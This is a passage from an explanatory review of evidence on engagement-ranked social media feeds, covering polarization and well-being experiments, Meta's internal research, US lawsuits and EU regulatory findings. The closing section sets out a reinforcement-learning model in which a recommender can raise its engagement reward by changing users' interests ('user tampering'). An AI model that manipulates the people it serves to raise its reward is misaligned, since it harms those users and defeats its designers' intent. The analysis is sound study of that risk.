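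The successful experiments show that researchers can design a feed that makes people slightly less hostile than the platform's own does, but they don't show that engagement ranking made people more hostile. Adding good news coverage to a chronological feed might reduce polarization just as much, in which case the benefit would come from the news rather than from weakening the engagement objective. Moving hostile posts down is closer to a test of engagement ranking, because Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplifies such posts.

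Their audit also helps explain how the results fit together. The political posts the ranking selected made readers feel worse about the other side right away, but that reaction may fade before a survey weeks later, or people may see too few political posts for it to make much difference to how they feel overall.

### Friends, creators and years of exposure

All these experiments change the feeds of individuals scattered across a platform, so they can't measure everything that would happen if everyone's feed changed.

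One thing they miss is the influence of friends. Suppose that a new feed directly lowers a person's hostility by an amount *d*, and that whenever their friends' average hostility falls by one unit, their own falls by a further *s*. In an experiment, a participant's friends mostly keep their old feeds, so the researchers measure about *d*. If the whole platform switched, each person's improvement would feed into everyone else's, and the total would be

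*d* + *sd* + *s*²*d* + … = *d*/(1 − *s*).

The total effect is twice what the experiment measures if *s* is 0.5, and ten times if *s* is 0.9. But an *s* of 0.9 would mean people copy nine-tenths of any change in their friends' hostility, which is hard to believe. Nobody has measured *s* for political hostility on these platforms. Stray and colleagues expect it to be positive, because less polarized users like and share less polarizing content. People could also shrink the effect, for example by looking elsewhere for the partisan content they no longer get.

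The experiments also underestimate the effect of ranking because creators keep supplying as many hostile posts as before. Milli and colleagues make this objection to the Meta experiments. Stray and colleagues likewise expect a larger effect if a platform adopted one of their feeds for everyone. They add that their extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones, where they do most of their scrolling.

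Time may matter most. Someone who joined Facebook in 2009 had used it for eleven years by the 2020 election. If those years had made them more partisan, three months with a chronological feed probably wouldn't undo it. The best evidence for this possibility comes from the experiment on X, where turning the algorithm on changed some political opinions and turning it off did not reverse the change. But those opinions were about policy and current events. Neither switch had any effect on affective polarization, so the experiment gives no evidence of lasting damage of that kind.

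### How large are the effects?

Americans' affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel toward their own party and the other, rose from about 25 degrees in 1978 to about 50 in 2020, according to figures Cunningham cites. The increase is 1.1 standard deviations and averages about 0.6 degrees a year.

On that trend, the 1.5 degrees that Stray and colleagues found equals two and a half years of growth, and the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found equals three and a half. Those are respectable effects for a change in software. But the comparison depends on the measure, because the wider index moved by only 0.027 SD, or about one year of growth. By either measure, more than nine-tenths of the increase since 1978 would remain.

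The Meta experiments could rule out a feed that makes people hostile quickly and reversibly, but not one that does so over decades. Their surveys measured polarization after about six weeks on average. If Facebook's feed had caused the entire national increase in polarization, and removing it reversed that increase at the same speed, six weeks without it would have lowered polarization by about 0.003 SD, a tenth of the experiments' margin of error.

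Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure, after allowing for differences such as how long people have used it and how many people it reaches. If the effect in the experiments was 0.03 SD, at the very edge of the margin of error, the total would be 0.3 to 0.6 SD, or roughly a quarter to a half of the national increase. He also says that the results are consistent with social media having caused all of the increase, but that would take a multiplier of about 37. These totals are upper limits, and if the true effect in the experiments was zero, the estimated total would also be zero.

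Cunningham himself doubts that social media caused most of the increase in US polarization, for reasons unrelated to the experiments. Polarization had been rising for about 20 years before social media existed. Many other countries have social media but no similar increase. Americans also get a lot of partisan material from cable television and talk radio, and he guesses that social media accounts for about a quarter of their exposure to political news. Between 1996 and 2012, polarization grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet.

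These points are strong evidence that feeds didn't cause the whole trend, but weaker evidence that they didn't contribute to its recent growth. The comparison of groups ends in 2012, when ranked feeds were still fairly new. Feeds may also indirectly affect people who never go online. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that journalists and politicians are very active on X and carry what happens there into traditional media.

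## Do engagement-ranked feeds make people less happy?

A feed could make someone miserable without changing their politics. Most experiments on this question pay people to stop using a platform, so they measure the combined effect of everything about using it, from seeing friends' photos to losing sleep. Far fewer have tested the narrower claim that Russell's argument depends on, that people would be happier on the same platform if its software maximized something other than engagement.

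### Paying people to quit

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 Facebook users. They randomly chose some of those who would accept $102 or less to give up the site for four weeks, and paid them to do it. The people who quit spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news, but they were also less politically polarized. Their well-being rose by 0.09 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and they still used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

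Two of the same researchers helped lead a much larger study, part of the Meta project that also produced the chronological-feed experiment. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to quit before the 2020 election, either for six weeks or for only the first of those weeks. The one-week group was the control. Since both groups had quit for a while, people in the six-week group had less reason to report feeling better just because they thought the researchers expected it. Afterward, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks.

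| Effect of five extra weeks away | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| New position of a person at the 50th percentile | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Size relative to the average psychological intervention | 22% | 15% |
| Share of the freed time that went to other apps | about three-quarters | all |

An effect of this size is equivalent to about four in every hundred people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result is the weaker of the two because it is not statistically significant after adjusting for the 61 outcomes in the researchers' plan. The average effect in seven earlier experiments was 0.11 SD, but those experiments had far fewer participants. The estimates from two of them, with about 150 people each, were 0.02 and 0.47, so the earlier experiments give only a rough idea of the effect's size.

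The last row of the table limits what the study can show about engagement ranking. People who gave up Instagram spent the time on TikTok, YouTube, Twitter and other apps, many of which also have engagement-ranked feeds, so the experiment compares Instagram with its rivals. If every such feed lowered people's mood by the same amount, the study would find no effect from swapping one for another, even if the combined harm were large.

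The sample is also unusual. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and all of them were willing to quit for $25 a week. Someone who runs a business on Instagram, or whose only friends are there, would probably have refused, and might have felt worse after quitting.

The election may have made Facebook and Instagram more unpleasant than usual. The control groups' mood fell by 0.07 to 0.09 SD around election day, and quitting offset more than half of that drop. But Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference in the benefit of quitting between people who were more and less involved in politics. One might expect a difference if political posts were to blame.

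### Facebook before it had a news feed

Facebook initially reached whole colleges at a time, so its early history offers evidence unavailable from experiments on scattered individuals. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when it opened to the public. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health.

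Their method compares changes over time at colleges that had Facebook with changes at colleges that were still waiting for it. In an invented example, the share of students with depression rises from 25% to 28% in the year Facebook arrives at one college, and from 25% to 26% at a college that doesn't have it yet. The one-point rise at the second college is an estimate of what would have happened at the first without Facebook, so the estimated effect of Facebook is the other two points. This works only if the two colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend. Braghieri and colleagues also compared students at the same college who had had access for different lengths of time, which avoids that assumption.

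Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the estimated effect of losing a job. On a standard depression scale, that corresponds to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect seemed to grow with exposure over periods of up to two and a half years, so studies lasting a few weeks may miss part of it.

The main reason seems to be that students compared themselves unfavorably with their peers. The effect was larger among students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority, and so had more reason to feel left out. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank.

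Facebook had no news feed when it spread through the colleges, as Allcott and colleagues point out in the 2020 study. So a social network can apparently harm people's mental health without any software choosing posts to maximize engagement. Ranking may have made the comparisons worse since then, for instance by putting the most admired holiday photos at the top, or it may have reduced them by placing news and videos above such photos. The college study covers too early a period to measure either effect.

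### How much of the time do people regret?

In their model of the two selves, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people correctly predict how a visit to an app will go. Experiments can test that assumption.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 study of about 2,000 American adults. An app on each person's phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then combined three findings.

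A randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day. If the response is proportional, raising the price of an hour by a dollar would cut use by about 22 minutes a day.

The second is that app use is habit-forming, so using an app less now makes people want it less later. Six weeks after the payments stopped, that group was still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

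The third concerns self-control. Another randomly chosen group could set daily limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day and blocked the app when time ran out. Although nobody paid them to, 89% set limits, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests they doubted they would stick to their plans without it.

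As a rough illustration, the limits reduced use by as much as a charge of a dollar an hour would have, as if temptation made each hour seem worth a dollar more in the moment than it had the day before. Removing the temptation permanently would save more than 22 minutes, because lighter use one day weakens the habit that drives use the next. Allcott and colleagues combine these effects in a full economic model and estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total.

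That figure depends on the model and on an experiment whose surveys helped people choose limits that matched their goals. It also predates the boom in short videos. But the estimate rises when the researchers reweight the sample to resemble the country's population.

In their original paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song add that people pay little attention to how habits form and are partly unaware of their own self-control problems. Kleinberg and colleagues' model leaves this out. A person who expects to watch for ten minutes but stays for forty may open the app on evenings when they would have been better off not opening it.

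People can use something too much and still benefit from it. The researchers value the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms give Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion in value a year. Paying people to cut back raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 SD, but mostly because they could concentrate better. The effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not significant.

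The experiment didn't vary how any feed chose its posts, and its total includes time in web browsers. People in the same survey also said they ate too much unhealthy food. Ranking probably adds to the unwanted time, since Guess and colleagues found that people with a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. But nobody has measured whether those people had wanted to cut that time.

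### Paying for everyone to leave

Most estimates of what platforms are worth come from asking people how much money they would need to give one up while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, suspected that this method fails to separate two reasons for a high answer. A student may need a large payment to leave TikTok because she enjoys it, or because she would hate being the only one not on it.

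The researchers asked more than 1,000 students at American colleges to put a price on three arrangements, each lasting four weeks. In the first, the student quits alone. In the second, the student quits when the other participants at the same university have also been asked to quit for pay. In the third, all the participants, including the student, quit together. The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, so the answers could have real consequences.

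| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others are quitting | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would *pay* for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The first and third rows together reveal how bad it is to be left out. Count a world without TikTok as zero. Let *u*₁ be the value to a student of using TikTok when everyone else does, and *u*₀ the value of not using it when everyone else does. Then

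*u*₁ − *u*₀ = 55 and *u*₁ = −24,

so *u*₀ = −79.

On average, then, TikTok's existence costs these users $24 if they join and $79 if they stay out, so they join. This can happen without anyone being weak-willed or mistaken, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person's best choice leaves the whole group worse off. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked people why they still used a platform they wished didn't exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out. Students who weren't on TikTok also disliked it, and including them raises the average payment for a campus without TikTok to $43 (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*).

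To check whether the students were just expressing disapproval of big technology companies, the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as maps. People were somewhat less attached to these when everyone would lose them, but they still wanted them to exist. A more serious problem is that participants put the chance of the mass deactivation happening at only about 45%, so they may have offered more money than they would really pay. But those who thought it more likely were even keener to be rid of the platform. The sample is also selective, since only about half the people who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and women were overrepresented.

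If the result is right, the experiments in which people quit alone underestimate what they would gain if everyone quit, because the participants were still missing out. Their mood improved slightly anyway.

A chronological Instagram could trap people in the same way, because they would still fear missing what their friends do there. But the trap is another reason to distrust engagement as a measure of value. An hour spent scrolling out of fear of being left out adds as much to total engagement as an hour spent enjoying the app. A company can also raise the total by making it more painful to stay away, and Bursztyn and colleagues argue that platforms already have features that do little except penalize people without accounts.

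### Changing only the ranking

Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter is the best evidence that ranking itself affects how people feel. Engagement-ranked tweets made readers both happier and angrier, but these were reactions to individual tweets, seconds after reading them.

Experiments that changed people's feeds for weeks have found no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on well-being from switching X's ranking on or off, and Stray and colleagues detected none from five alternative feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X.

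These null results may not rule out a small benefit from changing the ranking. If ranking were responsible for all the unhappiness that Facebook causes, fixing it should help about as much as quitting does, which is roughly 0.06 SD. Stray and colleagues could just about detect a change of 0.027 SD in polarization when they combined all five feeds. If they measured well-being about as precisely, they would probably have detected a benefit of 0.06 SD but could easily have missed one of 0.02 SD.

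So the five feeds probably didn't deliver the full benefit of quitting. This is a weaker defense of engagement ranking than it sounds, because the feeds didn't reach people's phones, and Stray and colleagues designed them to reduce hostility or increase knowledge of the news, which doesn't necessarily make people happier. A feed designed to improve well-being directly, perhaps by showing fewer strangers whom users might envy or by running out of posts after twenty minutes, might do better, but the existing experiments on ranking don't show whether it would.

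### The dispute over teenagers

The deactivation experiments enrolled only adults, but the most heated debate is about adolescents. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that social media is a major cause of an epidemic of mental illness among teenage girls. In a 2024 review in *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers replied that the research doesn't support his claim.

Haidt's side can cite the timing. Braghieri and colleagues note that the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, as social media was becoming a normal part of growing up. Their own study provides causal evidence that Facebook harmed college students, who are just above school age. Under what they call relatively strong assumptions, they calculate that Facebook's introduction explains about 24% of the rise in severe depression among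 college students over two decades. In the 2020 experiment, women aged 18 to 24 benefited more than any other group from quitting Instagram, with an improvement of 0.111 SD. If teenagers are caught in the same kind of trap as the college students, studies that compare individual users with non-users will miss part of the harm, because the non-users suffer from being left out.

Odgers's side can reply that nearly all the evidence on teenagers themselves is correlational, and that the correlations are small and inconsistent. They may also arise because distressed teenagers turn to their phones. Hancock and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis of 226 correlational studies, which weren't limited to teenagers, found almost no association between social media use and overall well-being, but small associations with depression and anxiety. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that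 the research didn't show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

The 2020 study gives Odgers's side some support. Allcott and colleagues also analyzed their data with the usual non-experimental methods, and the results differed unpredictably from the experiment's, sometimes even in sign. This undermines both alarming and reassuring correlations, so reviews of such studies can't settle the question either way.

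The size of the experimental effects doesn't settle the question either. Psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, and quitting Instagram improved that age group's emotional state by about 17% of that amount. Allcott and colleagues warn that this figure doesn't measure Instagram's share of the trend, because a whole generation adopting an app over 15 years is very different from one person giving it up for five weeks.

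This evidence makes it reasonable to believe that social media harms some young people, but not to be confident that it caused most of the decline. A stronger test would remove the apps from whole schools or friendship groups, chosen at random, so that nobody had to quit alone.

The argument is also mostly about platforms and phones, and only partly about ranking. Instagram, the app people worry about most for girls, showed posts in chronological order until 2016, several years after the decline that Haidt describes had begun. If Instagram caused the early part of that decline, it did so without an engagement-ranked feed.

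### Harm to a minority

An average effect of 0.06 SD could mean that everyone who quits feels very slightly better. It could also mean that one person in twenty improves by 1.2 SD, a life-changing amount, and the rest don't change. Or a fifth of people might gain 0.5 SD while everyone else loses 0.05 SD because they miss their friends. These three cases call for quite different responses.

Researchers can't observe the same person both on and off Facebook in the same month, so they look for groups that respond differently. In the model of Allcott and colleagues, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. At the colleges, the harm was greatest among students whose age, sex and similar traits made them most susceptible to mental illness, according to the researchers' predictions. Those students also became more likely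 to be diagnosed with depression and to take antidepressants, which is harder to dismiss than a small shift in survey answers.

Other attempts to identify who is most vulnerable have given inconsistent results. In the 2018 experiment, quitting Facebook helped people more if they were unhappy to begin with, but the much larger 2020 study found no significant difference by initial happiness or between heavy and light users. The 2020 study's finding about young women on Instagram came from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large estimate for this group (p = 0.002), but the evidence that the effect differs between age and gender groups is weaker (p = 0.062).

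Subgroup analysis also helps only if researchers recorded a trait that the people at risk share. A teenager with an eating disorder whose feed fills with extreme diets may have the same age, sex and screen time as a classmate who watches football. If researchers didn't ask about eating disorders, they would average the two together.

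## What have company documents, courts and regulators established?

A court examines one person's life in detail, so it can identify serious injuries that researchers can miss when they average over thousands of people. Lawsuits have also brought out internal research and memos that outside academics couldn't have obtained. A company document can show what the company measured and knew, a court decides who is legally responsible for a particular injury, and a regulator decides whether a company has met its legal duties. But nobody in these proceedings set out to measure what engagement ranking does to people in general.

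### Meta's internal research

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published extracts from Instagram's internal research on teenagers, which Frances Haugen had leaked. The best-known slide, from 2019, read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to another, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

Facebook, as Meta was then called, replied that the one-in-three figure applied only to girls who already had problems with body image. It added that the survey had asked about 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, and that on the other 11, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than worse. The company published two of the slide decks with its own annotations, but not the underlying data.

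Both the slides and the reply depend on teenagers' own accounts of how Instagram affected them. A girl can report that she feels bad after scrolling, but she can't know how she would have felt that month without the app. The slides are therefore good evidence that Meta's researchers saw a problem and told their colleagues, but much weaker evidence of how much harm Instagram caused. They also don't separate the effects of the ranking from those of everything else on the app.

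Meta later came closer to measuring cause and effect in Project Mercury, a 2020 study with the survey company Nielsen. The study became public in November 2025, when Reuters reported on a court filing by US school districts suing the social media companies. According to internal documents quoted in the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then stopped the work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results, although a Meta researcher maintained that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed.

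The objection is reasonable in principle, since people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better after a week away because they expect to. But Allcott and colleagues' 2020 experiment, which was designed to reduce this problem, still found a small benefit from quitting, so the direction of Meta's result is believable. Its size is harder to judge because Meta never published the study, so no peer reviewer has checked how it chose the participants or how large the effects were. Like other experiments in which people quit, Meta's study tested Facebook as a whole.

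If a company can stop a project when the early results look bad, its published research will be more reassuring than its research as a whole. This is less of a worry for the 2020 election experiments, because Meta couldn't block their results.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman named Kaley, identified in court papers as K.G.M. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and was 20 at the time of the verdict. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplaying videos, constant notifications and beauty filters, which they called a "digital casino". She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, and that she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing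 preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance.

A jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn users, according to Duffy, in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. Snap and TikTok had settled with the plaintiff before the trial.

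The jurors had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her problems, and whether the design was to blame. They didn't have to decide that the apps had created those problems. More than one thing can be a substantial factor. If a speeding driver skids on ice, a court can hold the driver responsible without working out what percentage of the crash was due to the ice.

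That standard matters because the companies' main defense was that Kaley's troubles had other causes. They pointed to medical records indicating emotional and physical abuse at home, and to her therapist, who had never recorded social media as a factor. YouTube added that her account showed little daily use, but her lawyer replied that she often watched without logging in. A juror could have accepted that her home life caused most of the harm and still found against the companies. The 70% figure is only a division of responsibility between Meta and YouTube, not an estimate of how much of her illness either app caused.

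The trial also produced documents about Meta's intentions. One described a plan to "win big with teens" by attracting children before they became teenagers. According to an internal memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although users are supposed to be at least 13. Duffy reports that Meta allowed filters that alter a user's face despite warnings from employees and 18 experts. These documents show that people at the company deliberately pursued young users' time, which is different from a ranking algorithm finding a harmful strategy that nobody intended.

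Mark Zuckerberg told the jury that safety had always been a priority, and asked why people would "keep using the product" if they weren't having a good experience. He treated continued use as evidence that people value the product, an inference that Kleinberg and colleagues' model and the experiments on self-control call into question.

On June 9, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial. Google and Meta had invoked Section 230, a federal law under which platforms generally aren't liable for what their users post. Kuhl replied that the law doesn't cover the companies' own design choices, and that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Kaley was "harmed by the design features of Instagram, regardless of any of the content". Meta appealed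 in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and Google has said it will too. Meta's stated objections are about Section 230 and free speech, so the appeal court could rule for it on those grounds without deciding anything about Kaley's health.

### New Mexico and the settlements

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case concerned sexual predators who reached children through Instagram and Facebook, though news reports often pair it with the Los Angeles one. The jury found that Meta had violated state consumer protection law by misleading consumers about how safe its platforms were, which a platform could do with any kind of feed. In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty that has even less to do with engagement. The Korea Times' *Meta settles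 with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that the penalty followed a jury's finding that Meta had deceived people on Facebook about the privacy of their data and how it handled hate speech. Meta plans to appeal.

Kaley's case was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide the resolution of thousands of others. In early November, it was still the only one of these personal-injury cases that a jury had decided. A plaintiff known as R.K.C. settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and then withdrew the claims against Meta, according to HeadTopics' *Snap settles social media addiction trial days after Meta*. The first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. Two more teenagers were due to go to trial in Los Angeles in November, but Meta settled during jury selection, and Snap settled on November 2, two days before opening statements.

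The largest settlement came in August, several days into a trial that state attorneys general had brought over harm to teenagers. Meta agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teens and to pay up to $18 billion in total to nearly every state and territory. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) gives the figure as $17.1 billion. About $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube (CNA, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). Florida rejected the deal as too small, according to Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

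A company may pay $18 billion because it expects to lose, because trials are expensive, or because it doesn't want its executives questioned in public, so the payment is not necessarily an admission. The August deal came a day after Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified and before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Settlements also leave researchers with less evidence, because internal documents that would have come out at trial may stay private.

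### From one plaintiff to everyone

A verdict about Kaley is compatible with almost any average effect on young users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Instagram has 100 million young users and severely harms one in 10,000 of them, by one standard deviation (SD) each. All 10,000 could sue and deserve to win, but the average effect would be 0.0001 SD, which no experiment could detect. If Instagram instead made every young user worse off by 0.06 SD, the total harm would be 600 times as large, but probably none of them could win, because nobody could show that the app caused such a small change in one person's mood.

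The jury in a negligence case has to decide both whether the product caused harm and whether the company acted with reasonable care, which depends on what it knew and what it could have done. The jury only has to find the plaintiff's account more likely than not, and it hears from experts each side has picked. That is a sensible way to decide who should pay for an injury, but a scientist who wanted to know whether engagement ranking harms teenagers would need a comparison group, such as similar teenagers with a chronological feed, and Kaley's case didn't have one.

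The verdict also covers several features at once. According to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*, Kaley's lawyers criticized recommendations, but also endless scrolling and notifications, which would work just as well on a chronological feed. Beauty filters don't select posts at all. The companies may have added all these features to increase engagement, and if so, the verdict counts against engagement as a business goal. But it provides little evidence about engagement as the objective of ranking software.

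### Can a court separate design from content?

Critics of the verdict think the line that Kuhl drew doesn't exist. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), by the journalist Mike Masnick, asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but where every post is a video of paint drying. Masnick argues that nobody would be addicted to it, so the harm must come from the content, for which platforms aren't liable under Section 230. He quotes the legal scholar Eric Goldman, who says that platforms' offerings consist of other people's content and that the supposed line between design and publishing decisions "seems illusory to me". Masnick also worries that because every website makes such decisions, even a small forum could be sued for showing the newest posts first.

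The paint-drying example shows only that the design does no harm without interesting content. The design could still be defective, just as brakes can be faulty even though they do no harm while the car is parked. A better test would keep the videos the same and change the design. If Kaley would have stopped much earlier had each video ended with a blank screen, then autoplay affected how long she watched.

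The critics have a stronger argument about ranking. Autoplay works the same way for any video, but ranking selects posts, and its effects depend on which ones it selects. The jurors in Los Angeles were instructed to ignore content. If they followed that instruction, they can't have held Instagram responsible for picking posts that were worse for Kaley than the ones she would otherwise have seen. But that is how engagement ranking is supposed to cause harm, both in Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter and in Russell's argument. The legal strategy that got the case past Section 230 also kept it from testing this mechanism, which matters most for the claim about fixed objectives.

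### Europe's cases against TikTok and Meta

European regulators don't have to avoid content in this way. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires large platforms to identify and effectively limit risks to their users. The European Commission, which enforces the law, announced three preliminary findings about the design of feeds in 2026.

| Date | Platform | Main concern | Changes the Commission suggests |
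|---|---|---|---|
| February | TikTok | Compulsive use | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks, adapt the recommender |
| July | Instagram and Facebook | Compulsive use | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender "less engagement-oriented" |
| November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of harmful videos | Rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, improve user controls, test the algorithm regularly |

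The first two findings are mostly about risks that the companies allegedly ignored. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission says TikTok disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission makes a similar complaint about Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), and adds that teenagers can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools. The Commission says it examined internal data and documents from both companies, reviewed the scientific research and interviewed experts on behavioral addiction. But the law is about managing risk, so the Commission can find a breach without showing how many people a feed has harmed, and its announcements don't estimate that number.

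The November finding bears most directly on engagement ranking. If someone keeps watching videos about weight loss, TikTok's software treats this as interest and shows them more, which the Commission says can worsen an eating disorder. Users can press "not interested", but the button may have little effect because, as Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains, the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests. TikTok has disclosed little about its ranking, so this would be valuable evidence if it holds up. It would show that when a user's stated and revealed preferences conflict, the software follows the revealed ones. This can happen without the user's tastes changing, since someone with an eating disorder may have been unable to look away from such videos from the start.

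TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). It had called the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Some lawyers are also skeptical. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis of the July finding against Meta is contestable and that the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism.

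If TikTok stopped using viewing time, researchers could learn a lot by comparing users before and after the change. They could learn more if TikTok introduced it in different countries at different times. But the Commission also wants screen-time breaks and less infinite scroll. If TikTok made all these changes at once and users felt better, researchers couldn't tell whether the new objective had helped.

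All three cases were still open at last report. A Commission spokesperson said in September that Meta and TikTok could still offer commitments, but that there was "nothing satisfactory on the table", according to Eunews (2026). If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. By early December it had reached 20 preliminary findings under the DSA but had fined only three companies, the retailers Temu and AliExpress and the social network X, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It had also just closed a different case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta promised, among other things, to make illegal content easier to report. The cases on addictive design could end the same way, with changes to the apps but no final ruling on whether the feeds did harm.

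## Why would an engagement-maximizing system change what users want?

Most of the harms the studies, courts and regulators have described could happen without anyone's tastes changing. Russell's claim requires tastes to change, and a formal model can show why a recommender system would have an incentive to change them.

### Adding the user's interests to the model

Engineers who apply reinforcement learning to a feed usually treat the task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of making choices in sequence. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out a typical version with five parts:

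- The state is what the software has on record about how its recent recommendations did, such as a user's clicks on each category of article over the past hour and the past day.
- An action is a recommendation of one item or a bundle of items.
- The reward is a number calculated from engagement, such as one point per click.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action.
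- The discount factor, *γ*, sets how much later rewards count.

To maximize the discounted sum of rewards, the software learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

The state omits most facts about the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The software has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. To explain the difference, the model needs another variable, *θ* (theta), for the interests behind the clicks. The software doesn't observe *θ* directly, but *θ* affects what the user clicks on next, and reading an article may change *θ*.

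Kasirzadeh and Evans draw these relationships as a causal diagram, with an arrow wherever one variable can affect another. Two kinds of path lead from a recommendation to a reward:

recommendation → recorded clicks → reward

recommendation → interests (*θ*) → later recorded clicks → reward

A recommender system can earn clicks by finding things users already like, which is what its designers want, or by changing what users like. A click earns the same reward either way. Because the choice of recommendation can affect the expected reward by changing users' interests, the system has what researchers call an instrumental control incentive over those interests.

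A system has an incentive to change users' interests only if it can cause a change that would raise its reward. If it can, Kasirzadeh and Evans say that it can learn "user tampering", their term for influencing users' opinions as a means to later engagement. To define when a system actually does this, they compare it with the same system trained in an imaginary world where recommendations never affect interests. If the two would ever make different recommendations in the same state, the real system is exploiting user tampering.

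The arrow from recommendations to interests is an assumption, and the diagram doesn't show how strong the effect is. The arrow also covers more than preference shift, because Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Just learning that a good cookery channel exists could count as a change in a user's *θ*.

The diagram is more useful for working out which remedies could help. Researchers have studied in some detail the problem of a machine rewriting its own reward function. In a recommender system, the reward function stays the same, because a click is always worth one point, but the user, who is part of the environment, changes. Most of the remedies for reward rewriting therefore don't apply.

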